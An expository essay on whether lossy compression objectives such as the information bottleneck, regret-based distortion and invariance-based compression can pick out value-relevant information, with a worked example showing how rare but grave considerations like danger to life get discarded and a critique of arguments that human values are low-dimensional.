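# Can lossy compression objectives identify what information about values matters?

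## Rate, distortion and relevance: the background

Lossy compression stores or transmits data in fewer bits by permanently discarding part of it. A photograph that would take up about 25 megabytes as a raw grid of pixels takes up about 3 as a JPEG, and most people cannot tell the two apart. JPEG saves space by dropping fine variations of colour that human eyes are not very sensitive to, such as slight shifts of hue across a clear sky. MP3 drops quiet sounds that louder ones mask, along with frequencies outside the range of human hearing, so an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the whistle. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, points out that both formats work because their designers knew who would be looking or listening.

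Every lossy code depends on someone's judgement of what information can be discarded. For photographs, that judgement is easy to make and check. Some AI researchers now apply the same mathematics to human values. They compress text, records of which answers people preferred, or the internal state of a neural network, and examine what remains, hoping to remove the noise and keep the values. Whether this works depends on who decided what was noise, and the mathematics shows quite precisely where that decision enters.

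### Measuring information

The theory dates from 1948, when Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of how uncertain someone is about an outcome when they know only the probabilities. He asked that the measure change smoothly with the probabilities, that it grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and that it add up correctly when one choice is split into two successive ones. Only one formula fits, apart from the choice of unit. He called it entropy:

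H(X) = − Σ p(x) log p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. Mutual information is the difference that knowing T makes:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Mutual information is symmetric in the two variables and is zero when they are independent. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) describes it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual joint distribution of X and T and the one they would have if they were independent. The KL divergence, D_KL[p‖q] = Σ p log(p/q), measures how badly a forecast q does when the truth is p, and is zero only when the forecast is right.

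Mutual information can be measured without assuming any particular shape for the relationship between two variables, which makes it attractive for messy material like moral judgement. It also doesn't depend on what the symbols mean, which Shannon set aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". One bit about the colour of a shirt therefore counts as much as one bit about whether somebody will be hurt.

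### Rate and distortion

Let X be the input and T its compressed version. A code is a rule p(t|x) that assigns each input to a codeword, possibly with some randomness. Its rate is the mutual information I(X;T), the number of bits T carries about X. Rate alone is not enough to judge a code, since sending every input to the same codeword gives a rate of zero.

The other half is a distortion measure d(x,t), a rule that says how bad it is to replace x by t. Squared error is a common choice, as Bu, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression*, note in their review of the theory. Given a distortion measure, the rate-distortion function is the lowest rate that keeps average distortion down to a level D:

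R(D) = min I(X;T), over all codes p(t|x) with E[d(X,T)] ≤ D

Shannon proved that a channel whose capacity is at least this minimum can carry the source at a fidelity as close to the target as one likes, and that a smaller channel cannot. He found an explicit formula for white noise judged by mean squared error, in which each halving of the permitted error requires the same number of extra bits. Nobody had such a formula for most sources and measures of error.

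The E in the definition is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Shannon argued for this average by showing that any reasonable criterion of fidelity takes this form, provided that one can judge a system by watching a long and typical stretch of its work. That is hard to object to for telephone calls, but it is a substantive commitment for values, because some considerations seldom come up but have high stakes. By stakes we mean how much harm follows from ignoring a consideration in a case where it applies. A long enough stretch of cases will include these considerations, but they will be weighted only by how often they occur unless the distortion measure assigns a larger penalty to errors about them.

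Much therefore depends on the distortion function d, which the theory does not supply. Shannon thought that for speech and music, the structure of the ear and brain implicitly determines d. One of his examples was an intelligibility criterion, the fraction of words that listeners get wrong. He could not write it as a formula, but he thought enough experiments would determine it. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) treated the need to choose d as the main weakness of the approach. They argued that choosing a distortion function amounts to choosing which features of the signal matter, and that finding a "correct" one for speech is practically impossible.

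*Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) still lists "what exactly should we preserve?" as unresolved. It also discusses a third criterion beside rate and distortion, which is realism, or whether the output looks like a natural image. A decoder can produce perfectly realistic pictures at a rate of zero, because realism does not require the output to resemble the input. Similarly, a summary of a person's values could sound entirely human and carry no information about that person.

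*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) instead defines distortion as regret, the loss from choosing an action based on the compressed version. To achieve zero regret, a code only has to distinguish situations that call for different actions. That seems closer to what we would want for values, but someone still has to specify how bad each wrong action is, which is most of the difficulty with values.

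### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues proposed a way round the missing distortion function. Often there is a second variable, Y, that shows what matters in X. With a recording of speech, Y might be the transcript, and a good code would then keep the words and drop the voice. If Y is the identity of the speaker, the same recording calls for nearly the opposite code. Y is the relevance variable, and the information bottleneck is the objective that compresses X into T while keeping what T says about Y:

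maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)

Here β is the penalty per bit of rate, so a larger β means more compression. The 1999 paper put β on the relevance term instead, so a larger β there means less compression. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, give both forms.

Because T is made from X alone, it cannot hold more information about Y than about X. Once β reaches 1, the penalty for keeping information therefore at least cancels the gain, and the best code is an empty one. In practice the code can collapse at a smaller β. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe an experiment on images of handwritten digits in which the classes began to overlap as β rose, until at some critical value the code essentially no longer distinguished the digits.

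Below the ceiling, information can drop out in steps. The problem has an exact solution when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy work through. The optimal code splits X into separate directions, and Y accounts for some share of the variance in each. The code includes a direction only when β is below that share. In their example the shares are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so at β = 0.4 the code keeps two directions and discards the other two. Real data about values are not Gaussian, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a code can lose a feature with a weak but real connection to Y completely, rather than just blur it.

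### Choosing Y is choosing the distortion

The bottleneck looks as if it has done away with the distortion measure. It has one, though, and a few lines of algebra bring it out. Take the distortion between an input and its codeword to be the KL divergence between what each of them predicts about Y:

d(x,t) = D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]

Average this over all inputs and codewords. Because T is made from X alone, T adds nothing about Y for someone who already has X, and the average simplifies:

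E[d(X,T)] = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y)

*The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) calls this quantity the label-information loss. The data fix I(X;Y), and no code can change it. Making the average distortion small is therefore the same as making I(T;Y) large, and the bottleneck objective becomes

minimise E[d(X,T)] + β I(X;T)

which is a rate-distortion problem with a price on rate. Tishby and colleagues stressed that they had not assumed the KL divergence anywhere; it emerged from the optimisation. That is true, and it is a handsome result. But p(y|x) is half of the formula, so whoever picks Y has picked the distortion.

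Classic rate-distortion theory fixes the distortion measure before the search for a code. Here the distortion depends on p(y|t), which changes with the code, as *Comment on Deterministic Information Bottleneck* (2024) observes. If the codewords are instead forecasts, with every probability distribution over Y available as a codeword, the distortion between an input and a forecast is fixed in advance. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) uses this formulation, which goes back to papers by Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues in 2003 and by Harremoës and Tishby in 2007.

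Goldfeld and Polyanskiy reach the same result from an older engineering problem. An encoder sees only X, a noisy view of some hidden Y. A decoder must assign probabilities to the possibilities for Y and incurs a penalty of log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the true Y. If Y is what a person values and X is what that person happened to write, this is close to the situation that researchers studying values face.

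The formula also determines what counts as an error. Merging two inputs with the same p(y|x) loses no information about Y. Suppose Y records whether an annotator accepts or rejects an answer, and 30 per cent of annotators reject a crude joke while the same share reject a wrong drug dosage. The bottleneck can therefore give both answers the same codeword. The objective does not include people's different reasons for objecting, or the fact that one of the answers could kill someone. To make the stakes count, someone has to include them in Y, change the distortion, or change the weighting of the cases.

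### The material: preferences, scores and activations

Preference data consist of pairs of responses, each pair labelled with the response a person or a model preferred. They are the most common source of Y in work on values, because each label records a small judgement and developers can collect labels in bulk.

A reward model is trained on preference data to score responses. Developers then use its scores to train a language model, so any information about people's reasons that the reward model discards is missing from those scores.

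Activations are the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing an input. They contain far more information than the network's final answer, so researchers search them for information about values.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and it is active to some degree, or not at all, for each input.

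Conklin's essay uses the bottleneck to describe how training on preference data changes a language model. In the first stage of training, Y is the next word, and information is worth keeping if it helps predict that word. Training on preferences changes Y to what people prefer, which also changes what counts as distortion.

This is an interpretation, and its quantities are hard to measure. An ordinary network computes one activation for each input. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that I(X;T) in such a network is usually either constant or infinite, whatever the network has learned, and that some well-known measurements of "compression" during training actually reflected the clustering of similar inputs. So later work has to either add noise or use a proxy for bits. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use a proxy that softly assigns each activation to a set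 of random reference directions and computes the entropy of the result. Rate therefore means a literal number of bits in some of the work on values and a proxy in the rest.

### Which values

The word "values" covers at least three things in this literature, and each would make a different Y.

Y can stand for what annotators preferred. Their preferences are recorded as labels, so researchers can measure how much information a model holds about them. Conklin and colleagues estimated the mutual information between models' activations and preference labels, and found that it correlated with performance at 0.76 across 47 language models. That is good evidence that more capable models tend to more clearly represent the distinctions annotators drew, but it has no bearing on whether those distinctions were right.

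"Values" can also mean what a model's own answers express. Y, the variable to be explained, is then the pattern of the model's replies to questions. These replies are easy to collect in nearly unlimited numbers, but they describe the model and may not describe any human being.

"Values" can also mean what people would endorse on reflection, after more information and thought than an annotator has time for. Most people who worry about giving AI systems the right values have something like this in mind, but nobody has a dataset of it. Tishby and colleagues assume access to the joint distribution of X and Y, and that assumption fails for reflective values. There may not even be a single Y. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that societies do not agree beforehand on what counts as a risk, a loss or a right, and that people faced with the same event form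 different targets of inference.

The usual response is to use one kind of value as a proxy for another. Most often, annotators' preferences serve as the proxy for reflective values. When the two differ, the bottleneck objective does not reward keeping information that only reflection would identify as relevant, and later processing of T cannot restore that information once it is lost. Shannon had already shown that processing a received signal cannot increase the information it carries about the original.

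### Two senses of "identify"

A compression objective might identify information about values in the sense of selecting it, once someone has defined relevance. The information bottleneck is designed to do this, which is useful because a researcher who supplies preference labels need not know which features of a response influenced the annotators. Optimizing the objective can reveal whether it was honesty, length or flattery, and the result may surprise the researcher.

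The more ambitious sense is to discover what is relevant without being told. The algebra above doesn't do this, because Y is given in advance. The same gap arises for general-purpose models. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) note that a bottleneck is optimal only for a specific target, while a general-purpose model has to be ready for questions nobody has asked yet. They leave open what its target would be.

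Their experiments show how easily the two senses are confused. The researchers showed vision-language models an image and asked a yes-or-no question about one object in it. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could then recover almost everything else in the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question had not mentioned. The models' scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that could change the answer. The researchers had chosen to look for colour and supplied the labels, so it can be misleading to say that the activations "identify" the colour of a background cube. A classifier of this kind shows that information is available, not that the model uses it. The same applies to a classifier that finds fairness or harm in a model's activations.

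Sparse autoencoders come nearest to the ambitious sense because they are trained without labels. Their distortion measure is the error in reconstructing the activation. After the compression, a person reads through the latents and decides which ones are relevant to values, but can choose only among the distinctions already in the dictionary.

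## A worked example: three common considerations and one rare, grave one

Suppose four considerations can affect whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. Clarity matters in 30 per cent of cases, courtesy in 20 per cent, good sourcing in 10 per cent and danger to someone's life in 0.1 per cent. An error about any of the first three does one unit of harm, and an error about danger does 1,000. A compressed summary of people's values has room for only three considerations, so its designer has to leave one out.

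The obvious rule is to minimize the average number of errors. If leaving out a consideration causes an error wherever it applies, then omitting clarity causes 0.3 errors per case, courtesy 0.2, sourcing 0.1 and danger 0.001. The best summary by this rule omits danger. If we weight the errors by their stakes, the figure for danger rises to 1.0, more than the other three combined. Danger then becomes the first consideration to keep, and the summary omits sourcing instead. Danger ties with sourcing when its errors are weighted 100 times as heavily, because 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so a designer who judged danger 99 times as serious as poor sourcing would still leave it out.

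These frequencies are invented, but real ones are at least as lopsided. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,307 values from the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in 308,210 conversations that called for judgement. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, while three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent. Many rare values are harmless and specialised, such as "architectural clarity", so rarity alone doesn't indicate that a consideration is grave. But some rare cases are grave. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is half the frequency of danger in the example.

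### The same example with an information bottleneck

An information bottleneck imposes a penalty β on each bit of rate, and a consideration is worth keeping if it supplies enough information about the relevance variable Y to offset the penalty for the bits it uses. The number of considerations the bottleneck can keep is therefore not fixed.

Take each consideration on its own, and let p be the share of cases where it applies. In those cases the input contains one bit of content, such as whether the answer is clear or muddled, with both equally common. That bit settles the verdict Y, which is accept or reject. In all other cases the verdict is a fair coin. A code that records the consideration exactly has three codewords: "does not apply", "applies and is satisfied" and "applies and is violated". It supplies one bit about the verdict in a share p of cases, so I(T;Y) = p. Its rate has two parts.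 Recording whether the consideration applies takes h(p) bits on average, where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Recording the content takes another p bits. The code therefore beats an empty one when

p − β[h(p) + p] > 0, or β < p / (h(p) + p)

| Consideration | Applies in | Relevance gained (bits) | Rate (bits) | Exact code pays below β = | Some code pays below β = |
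|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 30% | 0.3 | 1.181 | 0.254 | 0.365 |
| Courtesy | 20% | 0.2 | 0.922 | 0.217 | 0.301 |
| Sourcing | 10% | 0.1 | 0.569 | 0.176 | 0.231 |
| Danger | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0124 | 0.081 | 0.091 |

As compression increases, danger is again the first consideration to lose its exact code. At β = 0.05, exact codes for all four considerations improve the objective. At β = 0.15, exact codes for the other three still do, but one for danger does not. Omitting danger from the three-place summary increased the loss only a hundredth as much as omitting sourcing, whereas danger's β threshold in the bottleneck is a little under half of sourcing's. The bottleneck puts rare considerations at less of a disadvantage because rate is also an average, so a consideration that seldom applies adds few bits to it.

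The last column allows for noisy codes, which can remain worthwhile at a higher β than exact ones. One such code flags only a tiny, randomly chosen share of the cases where an answer is dangerous. Each flag settles one bit of the verdict and uses about log₂(2/p) bits, the surprisal of a dangerous case. The code therefore improves the objective when β is below 1/log₂(2/p), and no code of any kind has a higher threshold here. Near that threshold, it protects poorly because it misses nearly every dangerous answer.

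Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) studied this threshold in general in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*. They trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping a fifth of the labels at random. With β above about 0.31 (their own β is the inverse of ours), the networks did no better than guessing, and below it accuracy rose sharply. Their analysis ties the threshold to a "conspicuous subset" of examples, which is large or typical and has labels that are confident and unusual elsewhere in the data. A rare consideration applies to few examples, and their labels may also be less confident. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two raters who each judge correctly 85 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree about that often. If verdicts on danger were that noisy, the exact code's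 threshold would fall from 0.081 to about 0.03.

The figures in the table don't depend on the stakes, so they would all stay the same even if an error about danger caused a million units of harm. *Weighted entropy* (Kelbert, Stuhl and Suhov, 2017) illustrates the problem with two pieces of news, severe weather far away and a tree that has fallen on cars near your parking lot. If the two events are equally improbable, they carry the same amount of information, although you would much rather know about the tree. Weighted entropy multiplies each outcome's contribution by a number representing its value. If we multiply the relevance of danger by 1,000, encoding danger exactly improves the objective at any β below about 81.

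Kelbert and colleagues show that a weighted KL divergence is guaranteed to be non-negative only when the weights satisfy an extra condition, so weights on the outcomes of Y can make a wrong forecast score better than a perfect one. Weights on the input cases avoid this problem because they only scale each case's divergence, which stays non-negative. Either way, the number 1,000 has to come from outside the theory.

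### Four choices in every objective

Both versions of the example depend on four choices: what counts as an error, which distribution of cases to use, how to combine the errors, and which variable to measure them against. Anyone who writes down a compression objective makes all four, though some may come with the standard formula.

The three-place summary counted an omission as an error, and the bottleneck counted lost information about a verdict. Many analyses of learning from human feedback use a loss between 0 and 1. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) does this, allowing either a count of wrong answers or a squared error capped at a maximum. The upper limit does no harm by itself, since dividing all the stakes in the example by 1,000 brings them within the range and leaves danger with the highest stakes. But counting wrong answers, or capping every loss at the level of an ordinary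 mistake, gives a threat to life the same loss as a missing source.

The distribution of cases can matter just as much. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a search through 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. An AI classifier picked out the requests for personal advice, then found 23 among them in which centrally relevant values conflicted. Those 23 were 0.23 per cent of all the requests but 25 per cent of the requests for advice. In a code for all chatbot traffic, such conflicts would be nearly as marginal as danger is in the example, but in a code for advice they would rank between clarity and courtesy, even without any weighting for stakes.

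Changing the distribution of cases is therefore one way to make the objective account for stakes. OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide because ordinary traffic contains so few, and warns that error rates on this set do not represent average use. Adding more of the rare cases also works when fitting a code. A designer who raises danger from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the cases gives it roughly 100 times the weight, which is about the break-even point against sourcing.

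Errors can also be combined by taking the worst case instead of the average, as *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) does. The paper studies AI agents that must compress a long history into a few memory states, and it measures distortion by how much reward the agent loses as a result. Several histories can share a state, within a tolerance ε, only if one action comes within ε of the best for each of them. By this standard, the summary of the four considerations must keep danger, however rare it is. But the standard doesn't determine which of the other three to drop, and it would rank a consideration with stakes of 2 that came up once in a billion cases above clarity.

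Frequency also matters when a system has to learn from experience. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* proposes a memory system that splits a shared state only after it has certified a conflict from the data, which requires a minimum number of trials of each action in each situation. If a situation arises once in a thousand cases, 100 trials of a single action take about 100,000 cases. Until then, the system may keep treating a dangerous situation like a safe one, even though its stated goal is to limit the worst loss.

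The choice of variable limits what the other three choices can fix. The example assumed that danger determines the verdict whenever it applies. Suppose instead that Y records whether users liked the answer, and that users can't tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. Knowing about the danger then doesn't help predict Y, so its relevance is zero, even with a weight of 1,000. Oversampling dangerous cases doesn't help either, because users misjudge those as well.

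Cao distinguishes what people really want, U, from the feedback they manage to give, Y. The loss depends on U, but the learner sees only Y and the context. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, each calling for a different action, and feedback carries at most C bits about which target is right. The chance of error is then at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. With 1,024 targets and 4 bits, a learner must be wrong at least half the time, and fitting the feedback more closely will not change that. Nobody has measured C for human values, so the formula shows how the minimum error depends on C and M, but not how large it is in practice.

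### Regret as distortion

One way to build a purpose into the distortion measure is to judge a code by regret, the value lost by deciding from the compressed version. In an example from *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, a system has 90 per cent confidence in each of two pieces of evidence, one from a clean source and one from a fragile source. Acting at once is worth 0.50 on the clean evidence and −0.10 on the fragile evidence, while checking first is worth 0.35 on either. A code that keeps only the confidence level merges the two. If both are equally common, the best single policy is always to check, with an average regret of 0.075. If fragile evidence makes up only one case in a thousand, the best single policy is always to act, and average regret falls to 0.00045, so the distinction looks hardly worth keeping. Acting on the fragile evidence would have to be worth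 about −75 for average regret to return to 0.075.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, use regret to decide what an agent should find out. Their agent faces an unknown environment E and may not have time to discover the best action A*. It aims instead for a target action Ã that is good enough and takes less information to identify. With β on the rate, the agent looks for the Ã that minimises

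E[(r(A*) − r(Ã))²] + β I(E;Ã)

where r is the mean reward of an action. In each round the agent draws a sample of environments that fit its experience so far. For each one it computes a set of probabilities over actions, which favours actions with low squared regret and actions that are also useful in the other environments. It then picks one of the sampled environments at random, acts on the probabilities for that environment, and updates its beliefs from the result.

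Arumugam and Van Roy tested this on "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. When the penalty on information was very high, the agent chose almost at random. When the penalty was very low, it behaved like Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks a plausible environment and takes the best action in it. At some penalties in between, the agent found the best option with less accumulated regret than Thompson sampling.

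They describe the penalty on information as the one thing a designer needs to set. That is fair for a bandit problem, where the rewards are already specified. But the method also requires a reward function and a prior, meaning initial probabilities for the possible environments. For values, the reward function is most of what researchers hoped compression would help them find, and the prior determines how likely the agent thinks a grave case is before it has seen one.

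Squaring regret also affects which considerations survive compression. If each case in the four-consideration example counts as a separate environment, omitting a consideration adds p times the square of its stakes to the expected distortion. The break-even stakes for danger against sourcing then fall from 100 to 10. If a single environment contains all the cases in their usual proportions, r averages over them before it is squared, and the break-even stakes stay at 100. Arumugam and Van Roy chose squared regret because it suits their proof, and they leave open whether another measure would work better in practice. Their setting didn't involve weighing lives against sourcing, but a designer who used the formula for values would be doing so.

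### Preserving every task that respects chosen invariances

Computing regret requires a list of actions and the value of each. The method in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) instead requires a statement of which changes to the input do not matter. People who compress data rarely know every question it will later be used to answer, but they may still know that the answers will not depend on, say, the brightness of a photograph.

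The designer declares certain inputs equivalent, and the code has to serve every task whose answer is the same for equivalent inputs. There are far too many such tasks to list, but one of them is the hardest, which is to say which group of equivalent inputs X belongs to. Call this label M(X). A code that preserves M(X) preserves the answer to every other task in the set, and the lowest rate that does so has a simple formula:

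Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ

Here δ is the loss in prediction, in bits, that the designer will tolerate on any task. Recording 1,000 flips of a fair coin in full requires 1,000 bits. If their order doesn't matter, M(X) is the number of heads, which has an entropy of about 6 bits.

Dubois and colleagues built an image compressor on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The compressor in effect treated an image as equivalent to its caption. On the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, it used about 1/1,100 as many bits as JPEG. A classifier working from the compressed versions was right 76.3 per cent of the time, against 76.1 per cent for a comparable model working from the original images.

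What remains in the code depends heavily on the declared equivalences. For handwritten digits, the researchers tried three sets of permitted changes, none of which altered the digit's identity. The rate fell from 185 bits to 79 and then to 5.7 as the changes became more drastic; the last set allowed them to swap an image for any other image of the same digit. All three codes are meant to preserve which digit it is, but they would differ greatly in how well they could answer a later question about handwriting. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the lost information can't be recovered if the desired tasks change, and suggest keeping an original copy, which seems sensible for records of people's values too.

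At δ = 0, this approach handles danger well. The code must keep every distinction that the equivalences don't remove, however rare, and nobody has to quantify the stakes. A small tolerance undoes much of this, because the guarantee covers the worst task but averages over cases within each task. If the four considerations are independent, knowing whether an answer is dangerous or safe, in the cases where danger matters, is worth an average of only 0.001 bits per case. A designer who accepts δ = 0.001 therefore allows the code to discard that knowledge entirely.

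Equivalences may still be easier to agree on than rewards, since people who disagree about what matters in an answer can often agree that the typeface does not. But a harmless-looking equivalence can remove the evidence for a grave consideration. Suppose a designer declares paraphrases equivalent and uses a language model to produce them. OpenAI counts implicit signs of suicidal intent as well as explicit ones, and an implicit sign may depend on wording that the model changes. The code would then give the worrying message and its innocuous paraphrase the same codeword, even at δ = 0.

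## The argument that human values are already compressed

Every method described so far relies on a designer to supply something about values, whether a relevance variable, a reward function or a list of changes that don't matter. The designer's job would be easier if human values had already been compressed into a short code. A researcher who compressed people's choices would then be looking for an existing structure of definite size.

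### A bottleneck built by evolution

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* claims that evolution compressed motivation into a small number of narrow channels, so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour locally. The post offers this claim in response to the common worry that human values are too complicated and inconsistent to teach to an AI system. The author does not commit to what the channels are, but has in mind the "steering system" that the researcher Steven Byrnes locates in the brainstem.

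If a person's behaviour depends on the world only through about ten signals, an observer has to learn how that person weighs ten things rather than thousands. Inconsistency is also less discouraging, because a lossy code gives the same signal to different situations. We should therefore expect some of a person's choices to conflict even if the underlying values are simple enough to learn.

The post supports this with evidence from language models. *Alignment is Localized*, which it cites, reports that four components accounting for about 15 per cent of the variance in a model's activations reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. The finding that a few preference pairs are enough to write good rubrics also supports the argument. The author also proposes a test on people. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of someone's choices should improve quickly over the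 first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that.

A commenter objected that a small number of dimensions is not the same as a short description. A language model may represent "elephant" with a single direction in its activations, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number. The direction only works because the rest of the model already contains the concept. Another commenter replied that the rest of the model is finite too, since a model with 8 billion parameters fits into about 8 gigabytes, including a decent approximation of goodness and everything else it has learned. This is a real but very loose upper limit on the rate (the number of bits needed), whereas the post's argument is about dimensions.

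Another objection to the step from genes to values is that even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple, people learn their values from those rewards together with a lifetime of complicated experience. The post's author conceded that each dimension could have a long description, "but not arbitrarily high".

### How many demonstrations would a learner need?

The post's numbers come from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that watches an expert, such as a good driver, and tries to do as well. They assumed that the reward in a situation s is a weighted sum of k known features:

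R(s) = w · φ(s)

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another one, or whether it is in the middle lane. The learner knows the features but not the weights. It averages each feature over the expert's demonstrations, then looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that produces nearly the same averages. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

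m ≥ [2k / (ε(1−γ))²] · ln(2k/δ)

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead rewards count, roughly 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The post compares 10 dimensions with 1,000, using ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first two rows of the table give the results.

| Setting | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21.2 billion |
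| Either γ, ε = 10% of the maximum total reward | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| The same, checking each feature separately | 1,200 | 2,100 |

Reducing the dimensions from 1,000 to 10 divides the number of samples needed by 177, which the post rounds to 200. Its author concludes that if complex values take at least 20 billion samples to learn, "we are doomed".

The post's arithmetic is right, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that a learner needs them all. The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10 per cent tolerance, but the total reward can be as high as 100 at γ = 0.99, so the tolerance is a tenth of one per cent of that maximum. The third row shows the result for a true 10 per cent tolerance.

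A learner can also avoid most of the extra demonstrations that added dimensions require. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm measures the gap between the learner's averages and the expert's by Euclidean distance, in which many small errors add up. To keep that distance within the tolerance, each of the k errors has to be smaller by a factor of √k, which takes k times as many demonstrations. But because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the loss in reward cannot exceed the largest error. The learner therefore only needs to keep each error below the tolerance, which removes the factor k from the formula and gives the last row. A thousand features then require less than twice as many demonstrations as ten.

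The tolerance can also let a learner ignore considerations that rarely come up. If the stakes of the four considerations in the worked example are scaled to add up to 1, danger has a weight of 1,000/1,003, or 0.997. Dangerous cases make up one step in a thousand. A learner that gets all of them wrong but handles everything else perfectly has a total loss of 0.001 × 0.997 × 100 = 0.0997 at γ = 0.99, just within the tolerance of 0.1. The guarantee from 21.2 billion demonstrations therefore allows a learner to ignore danger entirely. At a tolerance of 10 per cent of the maximum, a learner could ignore all four considerations.

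Low dimension may still be valuable, because somebody has to know what the features are. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent moved around a grid of 64 regions, each with a one in ten chance of carrying a reward. They ran their algorithm once with all 64 features and once with only the features for the rewarded regions. The second version averaged about six dimensions, which was possible only because the researchers already knew where the rewards were. If designers leave a feature out, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest reward the missing feature can contribute in any situation, which for danger is nearly the whole reward.

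### Summaries that many learners might share

If every capable learner found the same features, nobody would have to supply them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed something close to this in his natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets out its three claims. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information relevant far away from the system. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. Third, a wide variety of learners, including AI systems, will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

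A box of bouncing balls illustrates the first claim. A small uncertainty about the balls' positions grows with each collision until nobody can predict where a particular ball will be, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. A code that keeps only those three numbers discards almost everything about the box, but it keeps all the information that is useful for predicting the box's later effects elsewhere.

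The hypothesis bears on values because people care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about the quantum states that make them up. If the concepts are natural, an AI system that has learned to predict the world has already learned the concepts people use to state their values. It might not share those values, or even represent them compactly. *Alignment By Default* discusses whether a powerful learner trained without labels would "learn human values", and gives a chance of about 10 per cent that ordinary progress in deep learning leads to aligned AI.

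There is some everyday evidence for shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the plausible meanings before hearing it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove when one learner's summary must be recoverable from another's. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose that Alice's summary Λ meets two conditions:

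- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature of the gas meets both conditions. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one chunk gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such a summary a "natural latent", which is unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

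Bob's hidden variable must also satisfy mediation, so it must capture all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. That shared information includes Λ, because each part determines Λ on its own, so Bob's variable must determine Λ. Bob could also choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part on its own determines her summary.

In information bottleneck terms, Λ is a compressed version of X₁ that keeps all the information X₁ has about X₂. The relevance variable, X₂, is another part of the world, so no annotator has to label anything. This comes closer to discovering what is relevant than preference labels do.

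However, a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires some quantity that each part determines with certainty, and the parts must be independent once that quantity is fixed. Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts. Relevance to the rest of the world also differs from relevance to people. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) holds that the quality of an abstraction depends on how well it can be used to answer someone's queries. For example, a frictionless plane is an excellent summary for predicting how a block slides but useless for predicting whether the surface will scratch.

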